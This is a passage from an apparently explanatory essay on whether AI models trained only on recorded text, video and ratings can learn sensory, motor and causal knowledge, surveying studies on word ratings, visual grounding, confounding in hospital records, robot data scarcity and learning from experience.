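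In another test, telling a text model to imagine seeing a scene before answering questions about it had a small practical benefit. The model answered 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and the instruction raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1.

### Flowers, torsos and 4,442 words

These studies look for particular structures a model might have. Xu and colleagues instead asked how closely models agree with people across a large vocabulary. They used two published collections of word ratings, one from 829 people at the University of Glasgow and one from 3,500 people online. The collections have 4,442 words in common and together rate them on 18 features.

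Seven of the features cover qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant, exciting, big or easy to imagine a thing is. Six measure how much a person experiences something through a particular sense, such as "flower" by smelling, and include the sense of one's inner bodily state. The other five measure how much a person experiences something through actions of the foot or leg, the hand or arm, the mouth or throat, the rest of the head, and the torso.

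Xu and colleagues put the same questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. The models at first responded that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then compared each model's answers with those of individual people, using agreement between pairs of people as the standard. The table shows the number of features on which they found no evidence that a model fell below that standard.

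| Model | Features not tied to a sense or movement (7) | Senses (6) | Movements (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (text and images) | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 (text) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (text and images) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM (text) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The standard is lenient. One person's ratings include quirks and mistakes, so a model that gives the typical answer can agree with each person better than people agree with each other. GPT-4 did this for touch, sight, and hand or arm actions. But the two models trained only on text still failed the standard on all 11 sensory and motor features.

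A similarity analysis of whole groups of features gave less regular results. Agreement with people was consistently poor for movements, but for the senses it depended on the model. For the OpenAI models taken together, agreement was about 0.21 lower for movements than for features not tied to the body, but only about 0.02 lower for the senses. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both.

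Xu and colleagues suggest that movements are hardest for models either because people describe them less often or because knowledge of them depends more on having carried them out. The ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, the cause is reporting bias, and fuller descriptions of movements should help. The second would be a more serious problem for any system that only has records.

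These results are also old. The OpenAI models' answers date from May and June 2023, and the Gemini model was the first version. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a later open model, did about as well as GPT-4.

A model's judgements about the senses may differ from people's even if it organises its concepts much as they do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. With 24 worked examples, a large Llama model produced exactly the intended word 89% of the time. The similarities between its internal representations correlated at 0.78 with people's similarity ratings for pairs of words, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers. In another test, people picked the odd one out from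 pictures of three objects. The model's representations predicted their choice 52% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

The two sets of results are compatible because most similarities between things don't depend on any one sense. A suitcase resembles a backpack in its purpose, its contents and the people who use it, so a model can group them without information about how either feels to carry.

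### What comes to mind

Someone who hears the word "art" may think of a painting, a favourite concert, a feeling of awe or the idea of creativity. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether AI models produce the same mix of associations by repeating two psychological experiments on abstract words with 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4.

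In the first experiment, Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to list four things that come to mind for each of 293 words. Another model then sorted the answers into four groups: things people sense or do, feelings and other inner states, social matters, and associations with other words or ideas. For each word, the researchers calculated the share of answers in each group, then checked whether these shares varied from word to word as they do in people's answers.

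The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two separate groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used different words and different groups, the best model reached 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned things people sense or do about as often as people did, but often for different words. Larger models were no closer to people, and the models resembled each other much more than they resembled people.

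The ceiling of 0.97 makes the gap look somewhat larger than it is. It compares two groups' averages, and a single person's four answers per word would match a group's average less well. Chlapanis and colleagues ran each model ten times, but ten answers from one model may be more like ten answers from one person than answers from ten people. The sorting doesn't seem to be a problem, since the correlations hardly changed when people did it by hand for three of the models.

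The gap shrank when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models directly how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 features, including colour, touch, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.89, and larger models did better on this task.

Researchers looked for this knowledge inside two small Gemma models using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal numbers into separate features, each of which tends to become active for a particular kind of content. For most of the 14 human ratings, they found a feature that followed the rating with a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8, including some sensory ratings on which the models' own answers were poor. Picking the best of many features makes such a result look stronger than it is. But in one model, artificially turning up the features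 also changed what the model listed. For instance, turning up the feature for social content produced more social answers.

The models have learned more about feelings and sensations than their free associations suggest. Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text or larger models will close the gap between the models' associations and people's. That gap may largely result from training, since developers train chatbots to give helpful answers rather than to free-associate as people do. It could still affect the advice chatbots give, because people who ask for advice seldom list everything the adviser should consider. For example, a father who asks whether to carry a suitcase may not mention that his knee will ache the next day.

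### Teaching a model with ratings

If a model has knowledge that its answers don't show, a little training might bring it out. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They trained it on people's ratings of 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. The ratings covered the 11 sensory and motor features in the online collection that Xu and colleagues had used.

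This training raised the similarity score between the model's answers and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. On 7 of the 11 features, the correlation rose above 0.8. Taste improved least, to 0.56, perhaps because most words have nothing to do with taste and so have ratings close to zero. For the word "shouter", the untrained model gave similar, middling ratings to every feature, while the trained model gave high ratings to hearing and mouth actions, as people do.

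Wu and colleagues also trained a version on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses. It scored 0.58 on English words, much better than the original. Its score for movements also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35, although it wasn't trained on any movement ratings.

The training data contained no ratings of the words in the test. What the trained model got right about "shouter" must therefore have come mostly from its earlier training, together with what the other words had taught it about how people use the scale. Airline weight tags could teach a learner how to interpret silent captions, and human ratings may similarly teach a model how to turn what it has read into an estimate of what people sense. (The collection is public, so the training may also have helped the model to recall ratings it had already met.)

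The improvement depended on the format of the training. Wu and colleagues trained another version on multiple-choice questions about the senses and then asked it for ratings. On 5 of the 11 features it did no better than the original model, and its strengths and weaknesses stayed much the same. They don't report whether a model trained on ratings gets better at answering questions.

The ratings are themselves records. A person smelled flowers, thought about them and typed a number from 0 to 5, and the model learned from the number. So poor ratings from a model trained on ordinary text don't show that records can't carry this knowledge. They may partly reflect which records developers used, and partly how the researchers asked. GPT-4o-mini's original ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, slightly worse than no relation. Since the model can describe sunsets, it seems more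 likely that it couldn't express what it had learned as a single number with no explanation than that it lacked the information that people see them.

### What a rating measures

Someone born without a sense of smell could learn that people rate roses as strongly experienced through smell, much as Marmor's blind students learned that orange is close to red. A model that agrees with such ratings has facts about people's sensory experience. The agreement doesn't show whether the model has any experience of smelling, or whether it could control a hand well enough to pick a rose.

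Agreement with human ratings doesn't show much about understanding either, unless we know how the model arrived at its answers. A spreadsheet of the human ratings would match them perfectly without understanding flowers. Wu and colleagues' test is better evidence, because the model had to rate words that were not in its lessons. Stronger evidence would come from a model that used the same knowledge for another purpose, such as predicting which of two suitcase handles will hurt more after ten minutes. The failure to transfer from questions to ratings is a reason for caution, since we would expect a person who had learned more about touch to do better at both.

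Poor agreement is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the facts, it may misinterpret the scale, or the question may fail to elicit facts the model has. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by asking in several ways, as Chlapanis and colleagues did. If a model fails every version and training on examples doesn't help, the facts are more likely to be missing.

### Do pictures help?

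Xu and colleagues compared each model trained on images with an older model from the same company trained only on text. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 mainly on features related to sight. How closely people's ratings of a feature follow their ratings of sight accounted for 70% of the differences in improvement across the 18 features. For Gemini and PaLM, it accounted for 26%. Touch improved as well, perhaps because people see many of the things they touch. These results fit the idea that pictures supplied some of the missing knowledge. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI did not disclose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pictures.

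Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, made a closer comparison by testing models against versions of the same models to which developers had added vision. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people should be able to answer by imagining the situation. One question asks whether your elbows are higher or lower than your hips when you stand with your hands behind your back, and another asks which of four fruits has the roughest skin. The questions contained no pictures, so both models in a pair could take the same test. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after developers added vision. Guessing would give 25%.

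| Text-only model, and the version with vision | Questions about sight | Questions about other senses |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, LLaVA 1.6 | 32.6 → 35.3 | 52.4 → 57.6 |
| Mistral-7B, LLaVA 1.6 | 31.4 → 35.9 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.9 → 41.7 | 73.1 → 74.3 |
| Qwen2-72B, Qwen2-VL-72B | 52.8 → 54.5 | 86.3 → 87.5 |

In every pair, the model with vision did slightly better on the questions about sight, but the average gain across all questions was only 2.3 percentage points. The best model on the sight questions, which had no vision, got 61% right, while people got 85%. On hearing, touch, taste and smell, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% and people scored 88%.

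Models do better on questions about smell than on questions about sight, even though text contains so much about how things look, probably because of the kinds of questions used. Pineapples are often described as rough and coffee as bitter, so a model can answer the questions about touch and taste from what it has read. Many of the questions about sight involve turning, folding or cutting a shape, such as which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees. People can picture the turn, but few captions describe one. Models did better on questions about colour, and people scored only 66% on one of the two sets of colour questions.

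Yang and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini on some of the questions and tested it on others. Its score rose from 58% to 79%, but it averaged only 67% on the three kinds of question that involve shapes, symbols and the position of the body, compared with 91% for people. The same training did not noticeably help the Qwen2 models. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores don't show what current models can do. The comparison within pairs is more informative. It suggests that the usual training on captioned pictures adds little to what a model can work out about the physical world when it isn't given a picture.

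A second test by Yang and colleagues produced a similar result but is harder to interpret. They checked whether models represent a word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. Most models placed "dry" nearer to "wet" than to "waterless", which counted as an error. But "dry" and "wet" are both common words for how much water something holds, so in one sense they do belong together. The best overall score, 72%, came from BERT, a text-only model from 2018.

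### When the picture and the words disagree

If a model is given a picture, we can ask how much the picture influences its answer. Psychologists study this in people by giving them two conflicting cues, such as a shape that looks wider than it feels. The best policy is to weight each cue by its reliability, in proportion to 1/σ², where σ is the cue's typical error.

Suppose you estimate how heavy a suitcase is from a photograph and again from a written description, and each estimate is typically off by 2 kilograms. An ideal observer gives each a weighting of 0.5, so estimates of 20 kilograms from the photograph and 26 from the description combine to 23. If a sharper photograph still yields 20 kilograms but is typically off by only 1, its weighting rises to 0.8 and the combined estimate falls to 21.2.

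Xie and Alanwar ran tests of this kind on six models that take both pictures and text. All six shifted their weights in the right direction as the cues became more or less reliable, but by only 11% to 82% as much as an ideal observer would. In the suitcase example, a model at the lower end would raise the weight of the sharper photograph from 0.5 to about 0.53, whereas an ideal observer would raise it to 0.8. Many of the models' answers copied the text. Xie and Alanwar point to similar behavior in models that process sound, which answer questions about a speaker's voice from the transcript.

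So a model can receive sensory information and still make too little use of it. Xie and Alanwar's tests on robots suggest that the cause is more general than language crowding out perception, because in their tests a model ignored language instead. They tested programs that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In a scene where only the instruction showed which task to do, one program completed the right task on 97% of trials. In scenes where the arrangement of the objects had always given the task away during training, the same program followed a changed instruction on 0% of trials, because it had learned to do without the words. Another type of program followed the changed instruction 28% of the time and completed neither task 42% of the time, so the way developers train a program also matters.

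Xie and Alanwar added a tag identifying the task to every camera frame in the training data. The program never learned to use this visual cue either, because the written instructions already contained all the information it needed to fit that data.

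## Can a system learn from records what acting in the world teaches?

The robot program that ignored its instructions couldn't have learned from its training whether to follow them or the arrangement of the objects, because the two had always gone together. It would have needed demonstrations in which somebody changed one and kept the other the same. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation on this difference between seeing that two things go together and knowing what happens when someone changes one of them.

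Pearl distinguishes p(y | x), the probability of y in cases where x happens to be true, from p(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody makes x true. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, give the example of students who spend the least time on their problem sets and get the highest grades. Students who are good at the subject probably finish quickly, so telling the others to work less would not raise their grades.

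### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with the same disease, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. They judge how ill each patient is from a bedside impression and don't write it down. Treatment raises survival from 30% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones.

| Patients | Treated | Of these, survived | Untreated | Of these, survived |
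|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 350 (70%) |

The hospital's records contain only the last row, in which the survival rate is 12 percentage points lower for treated patients than for untreated ones. A learner that took this difference for the effect of the treatment would advise against treatment. But if doctors treated everyone, 70% of patients would survive (250 severe and 450 mild). If they treated no one, 55% would survive (150 severe and 400 mild). So the treatment actually raises survival by 15 percentage points.

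The two calculations for treated patients use the same survival rates with different weights:

p(survival | treatment) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

p(survival | do(treatment)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70

The first calculation gives severe cases a weight of 0.8 because they make up 80% of the patients doctors chose to treat. The second gives them a weight of 0.5, their share of all patients. If the records included severity, a learner could do the second calculation without treating anybody.

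If the records leave out how ill each patient was, adding more patients won't reveal the treatment's effect. At another hospital, all the patients might be equally ill, doctors might choose whom to treat by tossing a coin, and the treatment might really cut survival from 70% to 58%. Its records would look exactly like the first hospital's, so no analysis of the records alone could tell the two hospitals apart. Lange and Kording call the general problem confounding, and conclude that solving it takes either expert knowledge of which causes are plausible or a different kind of data.

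The records still limit what the survival rate under each policy could be. If doctors treated everyone, the half of patients who get treatment now would still survive 58% of the time, which contributes 29 points to the overall rate. The other half could contribute from 0 to 50 points, so overall survival would be between 29% and 79%. By the same reasoning, survival with no treatment would be between 35% and 85%. The true figures of 70% and 55% lie within these ranges, but the ranges overlap, so they don't show which policy is better.

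In a real hospital, the records would probably contain traces of the doctors' impressions. A nurse might note that a patient couldn't sit up, or a doctor might order extra tests. A learner could combine such traces to estimate how sick each patient was and correct part of the error.

A randomised trial of 400 patients could settle a question that a million ordinary records leave open, because it assigns treatment at random, regardless of how ill a patient looks. With 200 patients in each group, chance typically shifts the difference in survival by about 5 percentage points, so a benefit of 15 points would be hard to miss.

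Acting alone is not enough. A doctor at the first hospital who only counted her own results would also find that her treated patients died more often. She could do better by comparing treated and untreated patients who had seemed equally ill to her, using impressions that the records lack. Someone who has never treated a patient can also learn the right answer by reading a trial report.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

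Pearl arranges causal questions on three levels. The lowest covers associations, such as how often treated patients survive. The next covers interventions, such as how many patients would survive if doctors treated everyone. The highest covers what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a patient who died after treatment would have lived without it. Pearl argues that a system stays on the lowest level if it only optimises some property of its data "while making no reference to the world outside the data".

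Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, quote this passage and reply that it does not doom language models. Much of the models' training text describes interventions, such as experiments and attempts to debug programs, and these are still interventions even though someone else carried them out. A system that has learned passively may also get the chance to act later. The researchers therefore asked whether such a system could learn how to experiment from records alone, as a student might from a textbook, and then run its own experiments.

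In the simplest task, an agent (a program that chooses actions) faced five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The pattern of influences was new in every round. The agent could first set each variable to a value of its choice and see what happened to the rest. Then it had to make one particular variable as high as possible.

The agent learned only by imitating records of an expert program, which tried every variable in turn and then chose the best action. The variable D never influenced the variable E in these records, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated. In the hardest test, D was the strongest influence on E. The agent, now acting for itself, ran the experiments, found the new link and used D to raise E, earning nearly the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of any of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action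 had produced the highest value so far.

In a harder version, only five of ten variables mattered in each round, and a cue showed the agent which five. The agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations that had never appeared in the records.

The agent could not have learned from the records that D influences E. It learned a procedure for finding out, and follow-up experiments showed that the procedure worked only if the agent could intervene rather than just watch. Similarly, a system that has read thousands of trial reports might design a good trial for the hospital's treatment, but until somebody runs that trial, the system can infer no more about the treatment than the records allow.

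Another task used pictures of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which one. It could change an object, for example by making it the only square, and then pick it up to see whether a reward followed. After three such trials, it had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature. The agent learned this strategy from records too, but less readily unless it was also trained to predict short explanations, such as that the rewarded feature was shape and this object was the only square.

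Explanations mattered even more when the examples were ambiguous. In one version, every rewarded object in the records was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the records fitted three rules equally well, just as the hospital's records fitted two hospitals. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the uniquely shaped object, while those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. Someone who knew the rule had added the missing information in a sentence. But the agents followed whichever explanation they were given, so a false one would presumably have misled them just as reliably.

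Lampinen and colleagues also tried a text version of this task on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which two of the three features sometimes mattered and the third never did. The model could handle a new case where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had picked the examples that worked best on other cases, so the result shows what the model could do with careful prompting, not how models usually behave.

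Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The causal systems were small and had no loops, the agents could choose from only a few experiments, and each agent was built to fit its task. The researchers don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning, which they say can be much more efficient. A learner that has seen only correct actions may also not know how to recover from its own mistakes.

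The expert's records were also far more complete than most published research, since they included every step of every experiment. The study shows that passive training can teach a system to intervene, but it provides less evidence about how much of this skill a model picks up from the web.

### What video teaches about physics

Video shows many actions and their consequences, but usually without explaining them. In 2024, Bingyi Kang and colleagues tested whether a video generator could learn physical laws from footage. They trained models on computer-generated videos of simple shapes that moved and collided exactly as classical mechanics requires, then had the models continue new videos.

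When the new films resembled those in training, the predictions were nearly perfect. When familiar objects appeared in new combinations, the predictions improved as the training films covered more combinations. But when the speeds or sizes fell outside the range in the training films, the predictions were wrong, and larger models and more data did not fix this. The models seemed to copy the most similar case they had seen. Colour mattered most to the match, followed by size, speed and then shape. If all the red objects in training were balls, a red square might turn into a ball as it moved.

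These models were trained from scratch on a toy world, whereas a generator trained on varied footage has far more cases to draw on. That generator could produce convincing videos of ordinary stairs and suitcases without having learned any physical law. It would be least reliable in unusual situations, where a person would most want a prediction.

Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, think accurate prediction is not enough. They borrow the example of a system that has watched traffic lights and correctly predicts green, yellow and red. If the light breaks, or someone needs to stop the traffic, the system "has nothing to fall back on", because it has learned how the sequence goes but not how to change it. They argue this rather than test it, and the argument assumes that the footage shows only working lights. Real footage also shows broken lights, police officers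 directing traffic, and pedestrians pressing buttons. Lampinen and colleagues found that recorded interventions can teach a learner something about intervening.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, shows how much a system can learn from passive video when a small amount of robot data is added. Its developers first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and trained the network to predict a simplified description of what was missing, which is the approach LeCun favours. They then trained a second network on about 62 hours of robot arm recordings. These included data on the arms' movements, so the network could learn to predict how a particular movement would change a scene.

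The developers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. They gave it a picture of the result they wanted, such as a cup in a new place. The system predicted the outcomes of many possible movements, carried out the start of the most promising one, then looked again and repeated these steps. It could pick up simple objects and put them down elsewhere without practice in those laboratories.

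The system was trained on about 16,000 hours of ordinary video for every hour of robot data. It seems to have learned from the video what scenes contain and how they tend to change, and then from the robot recordings which of those changes an arm can cause. Video alone was arguably not enough, but the 62 hours of robot data were also records, made while people steered other robots, so the system learned the consequences of actions it had never taken.

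The tasks were short and simple, and success depended on the camera's position because the system had to judge from the picture which way each command would move the arm. The result still counts against Rafiee and Sutton's view that predicting and intervening are different in kind, because a small amount of the right data enabled a system that could only predict to act as well.

### The hundred-thousand-year gap

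Most skills people want from robots involve handling objects, but records of the motor commands for this are scarce. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), Ken Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest reported dataset from remote-controlled robots holds about one year of activity and took just under a year to collect. At that rate, robots would need about 100,000 years to have as much data as language models.

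The table compares the sizes of several collections. The figures for V-JEPA 2 and for the child are conversions from hours.

| Collection | Years of material | Does it include the commands that produced the movements? |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | 100,000 | No |
| Videos on YouTube | 35,000 | No |
| Internet video for V-JEPA 2 | 114 | No |
| Ambi Robotics' package-sorting robots | 22 | Yes |
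| A child's waking hours by the age of four | 1.8 | Yes, her own |
| Largest dataset from remote-controlled robots | 1 | Yes |
| Robot recordings for V-JEPA 2 | 0.007 | Yes |

Goldberg's estimate assumes that robots need as much data as language models and that collection never speeds up, and neither seems likely. Four-year-olds can pick up toys and climb stairs after less than two years' worth of waking experience, though they also start with whatever evolution gave them. So the gap partly reflects how inefficiently machines currently learn. Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, collected its 22 years of data in four years by recording what its working robots did, but all of it concerns handling packages.

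Goldberg argues that YouTube's thousands of years of people cooking, stacking cups and folding laundry lack the precision robots need. Researchers can track a hand in ordinary video only approximately, but a robot needs the precise position of each finger in three dimensions. An error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water. He doesn't expect anyone to solve this tracking problem in the foreseeable future. The video also doesn't show how hard the fingers pressed or whether the glass was slippery.

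Better recordings of people can avoid part of this problem. In late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported training a robot model on recordings of people doing household tasks. It tracked the positions of their hands and treated them as data from another type of robot. This nearly doubled the robots' performance in situations that appeared only in the human recordings, but it worked only when the model had already learned from a wide variety of robots, places and tasks. Human recordings may therefore become more useful as robot data accumulates, although hand positions don't reveal forces.

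Engineers can also let robots practise in simulators, which is faster and breaks nothing. Chen (2026), in *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation*, describes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that learned in simulation to walk, run and get up after a fall, and could then do the same in reality. Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for walking and flying, but says it is notoriously unreliable for handling objects. Grip depends on tiny deformations and on friction from microscopic surface features, which are hard to measure. A simulator is itself a kind of map, and a robot can't learn from it what the programmers left out.

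A robot that practises on real objects doesn't have this problem, because real friction acts on its fingers whether or not anyone has measured it. According to Chen, the QT-Opt system learned to grasp objects from more than 580,000 attempts by real robots. Collecting that many attempts is expensive. In *Robotic Learning with Autonomous Data*, the roboticist Sergey Levine says that most robot-learning systems still rely mainly on human demonstrations, and he presents learning on the job as an advance that has only recently begun.

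Goldberg proposes combining learning with traditional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, so that they collect data while doing useful work. Waymo's robot taxis already do this. No one knows how soon this approach could lead to a general household robot. Scientific American quotes Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, saying in March 2025 that the problem was "a few years" from a solution. Six months later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that profitable humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away.

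### Learning from one's own attempts

Collecting 580,000 demonstrations of every skill would be impractical. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They would do this through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

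Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then produced a hundred million more, about a thousand for every human proof, by attempting proofs and having a proof-checking program judge each step.

Silver and Sutton distinguish rewards based on what an expert expects from rewards based on what happens. For example, an expert can read a cake recipe and judge whether it looks good, or somebody can bake the cake and report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward grounded, and they think a system that learns only from experts' expectations can't discover a good recipe that the experts would reject. They also want systems to keep learning over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. A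 health assistant could then use a person's heart rate and sleep data to find out whether its earlier advice had worked.

Silver and Sutton also imagine an AI system trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits. People improved on such explanations by testing them against the world, and a system that never does so will repeat its sources' errors. The example is persuasive, but it concerns going beyond what people know. Silver and Sutton accept that imitating people can reproduce many human abilities competently. The critics of records deny that machines can get even that far in understanding, so they would need a further argument to use Silver and Sutton's as support.

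Records may also make learning from experience practical. In *Introspective Experience from Conversational Environments as a Path to Better Learning*, Musat, Tolins and colleagues (2026) write that from about 2015 to 2020, researchers put great effort into reinforcement learning in complex video games, hoping the skills would carry over to the real world. They say this effort had largely stalled by 2021 because systems that start from nothing have to discover even that objects still exist when out of sight. They cite an OpenAI researcher's estimate that starting from what a model has already learned can make further learning 100 times more efficient. AlphaProof, which began with human proofs, fits this account.

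Musat and colleagues propose having a system discuss each observation with itself, so that it learns from its own interpretation as well as from the raw data. This could help it use what it has observed, but by the data-processing inequality, the discussion can't add information about the outside world. If the system has only the hospital's records, discussing them won't reveal whether the treatment works.

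### Perceiving by acting

Some critics would say that even a robot that has made millions of attempts lacks experience in the full sense. Enactive theories of mind, which Rafiee and Sutton defend, hold that perceiving is something a creature does. To see is partly to know how the view changes with one's own movements, for example that objects shift to the right in the visual field when the eyes turn left. Similarly, a finger has to move across a surface to feel its fine texture. On this view, the kitten carried in the trolley missed out on motor practice and also never learned the connections between movement and view that make up seeing.

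The theory also says that a creature's needs and body determine what it notices. A creature has to stay alive, so its surroundings matter to it as food, danger or shelter. It sees a stair as something to climb only because it has legs that can climb. According to Rafiee and Sutton, reinforcement learning shares some of these ideas, since the system collects its own data and evaluates actions by their consequences. But people still choose the reward, and most programs process an image before deciding on an action.

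Hoffmann and Patni make a related criticism, that current robots are only weakly embodied. In animals, the body does some of the work of moving and perceiving. The facets of a fly's eye are more closely spaced towards the front, which compensates for objects to the side sweeping past faster, so the same simple motion detectors can work across the whole eye. Engineers have also built legs that walk down a slope with no motor or controller. Robots trained on large datasets mostly have standard cameras and two-fingered grippers, so their bodies do little of this work.

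If part of an animal's skill lies in the shape of its body, recordings of its movements may well leave that part out. But the animal didn't learn that part from experience either. An engineer who copied a fly's eye would get the benefit of its shape without any training data.

The strong enactive claim is hard to test. If perceiving is skilled activity, a model trained on footage does not perceive, however well it answers questions about stairs, and no experiment could show otherwise. Rafiee and Sutton admit they haven't turned their ideas into tests. They leave open what would count as self-maintenance in a machine (perhaps looking after its battery) and whether a program that uses software tools has a body in the relevant sense. The hospital example and Lampinen and colleagues' experiments give much better support to the more modest claim that learning goes better when a system controls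 what it observes.

### What today's models have tried for themselves

The argument's third premise, Access, is that a system trained on records has no other access to the world. This premise no longer accurately describes the leading language models, because developers now train them partly by reinforcement on the models' own attempts.

In one common method, the model writes several solutions to the same problem, perhaps 16, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If four are right, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the four right solutions more probable, each with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the twelve wrong ones less probable, each with a weight of 0.25. Nobody has to show the model a correct solution. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek, which found that a model given the right incentives "autonomously develops advanced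 problem-solving strategies".

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, far less than a page of text. But it gives the model information about its own mistakes, which no existing record could do because nobody had made those particular mistakes before.

In computer programming, this amounts to real intervention. A model can change only one line of a program, run it again and see what difference the change made. A model trained this way has the evidence that Bender and Koller's Java model lacked. In mathematics, a proof checker can test whether a proof is valid without relying on anyone's opinion. Models can also learn to operate a computer through its screen, as a person does, by clicking buttons and seeing what they do.

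In these areas, an attempt takes almost no effort, the result arrives within seconds or minutes, and a failed attempt can usually be undone. Most of life is different, and none of this holds for treating a patient or bringing up a child. A model can't try a treatment on 1,000 patients to improve its next answer, and if it learns from doctors' ratings of its advice, it is learning from what the doctors expect to happen. Running code also doesn't teach a model anything about friction, balance or pain.

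A language model can also find out things during use that it didn't learn in training. No model has carried a suitcase upstairs, but if a man with a bad knee asks whether he can, the model can suggest a small experiment: he lifts the suitcase onto the first step and reports how his knee feels. His reply will also be a record, but it will contain information that nobody could have written down before he tried.

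## Does good judgement need what records leave out?

If the man with the bad knee reports that the first step hurt, somebody still has to decide whether he should carry the case any further. The argument's fourth premise, Reliance, is that people make such decisions well by using something that recording loses. Critics usually support this premise by describing how people judge. Psychologists have also measured how good the judgements are, including those made without meeting the person.

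### Expert skill without rules

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described how people become experts. A learner driver follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With more practice she also goes by the sound of the engine, which is hard to put into a rule. An expert sees what the situation calls for and does it without having to work it out. The brothers concluded that a program built on rules would never get past the early stages, however many rules it had.

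In a test of the idea, Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers that he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He held his own against a slightly weaker master. The adding left little room for conscious analysis, so he was probably relying on what he saw on the board. But a written list of the pieces and their squares captures nearly everything that matters about a chess position. Kaplan may have been unable to put his skill into words, but it used nothing that a record has to leave out. Chess programs now beat every human player, and some of them learned without studying any human games.

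Dreyfus's main target was programs that follow explicit rules, and neural networks don't work that way. He accepted this in the 1990s, but argued that a network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their sense of what matters, which he thought would require human needs and a body that can get hurt. Language models sometimes generalise strangely, but they also answer many new questions sensibly, so some of this generalising doesn't require a body, though some might.

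### Caring about the answer

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith sets a different standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do well "reckoning", which includes calculating and finding patterns. Judgement, in his sense, also requires holding oneself answerable to the world. Suppose a navigation system tells a driver to go straight on when there is a river ahead. The system has followed its map correctly, but the driver brakes because she treats the map as a claim about the land and cares whether it is true.

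A machine can have part of this. When a program runs the code it has written and rewrites whatever fails, something outside its own predictions corrects it. Smith would say this isn't enough, because nothing matters to the program. He takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't "give a damn".

Even if that is true, it supports Reliance less than it seems to. Caring is not information about knees or suitcases that a diary left out. A system could have perfect records without caring, and a nurse may care a great deal even if her records are poor. So Smith has identified something that machines may lack, but it was not lost in recording. It is also unclear how much caring improves a decision. Someone who cares will check her work, but a developer can make a program check its work every time.

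Smith worries that people will hand tasks that need judgement to systems that can only reckon. He doesn't claim that no machine could ever judge.

### Four decks of cards

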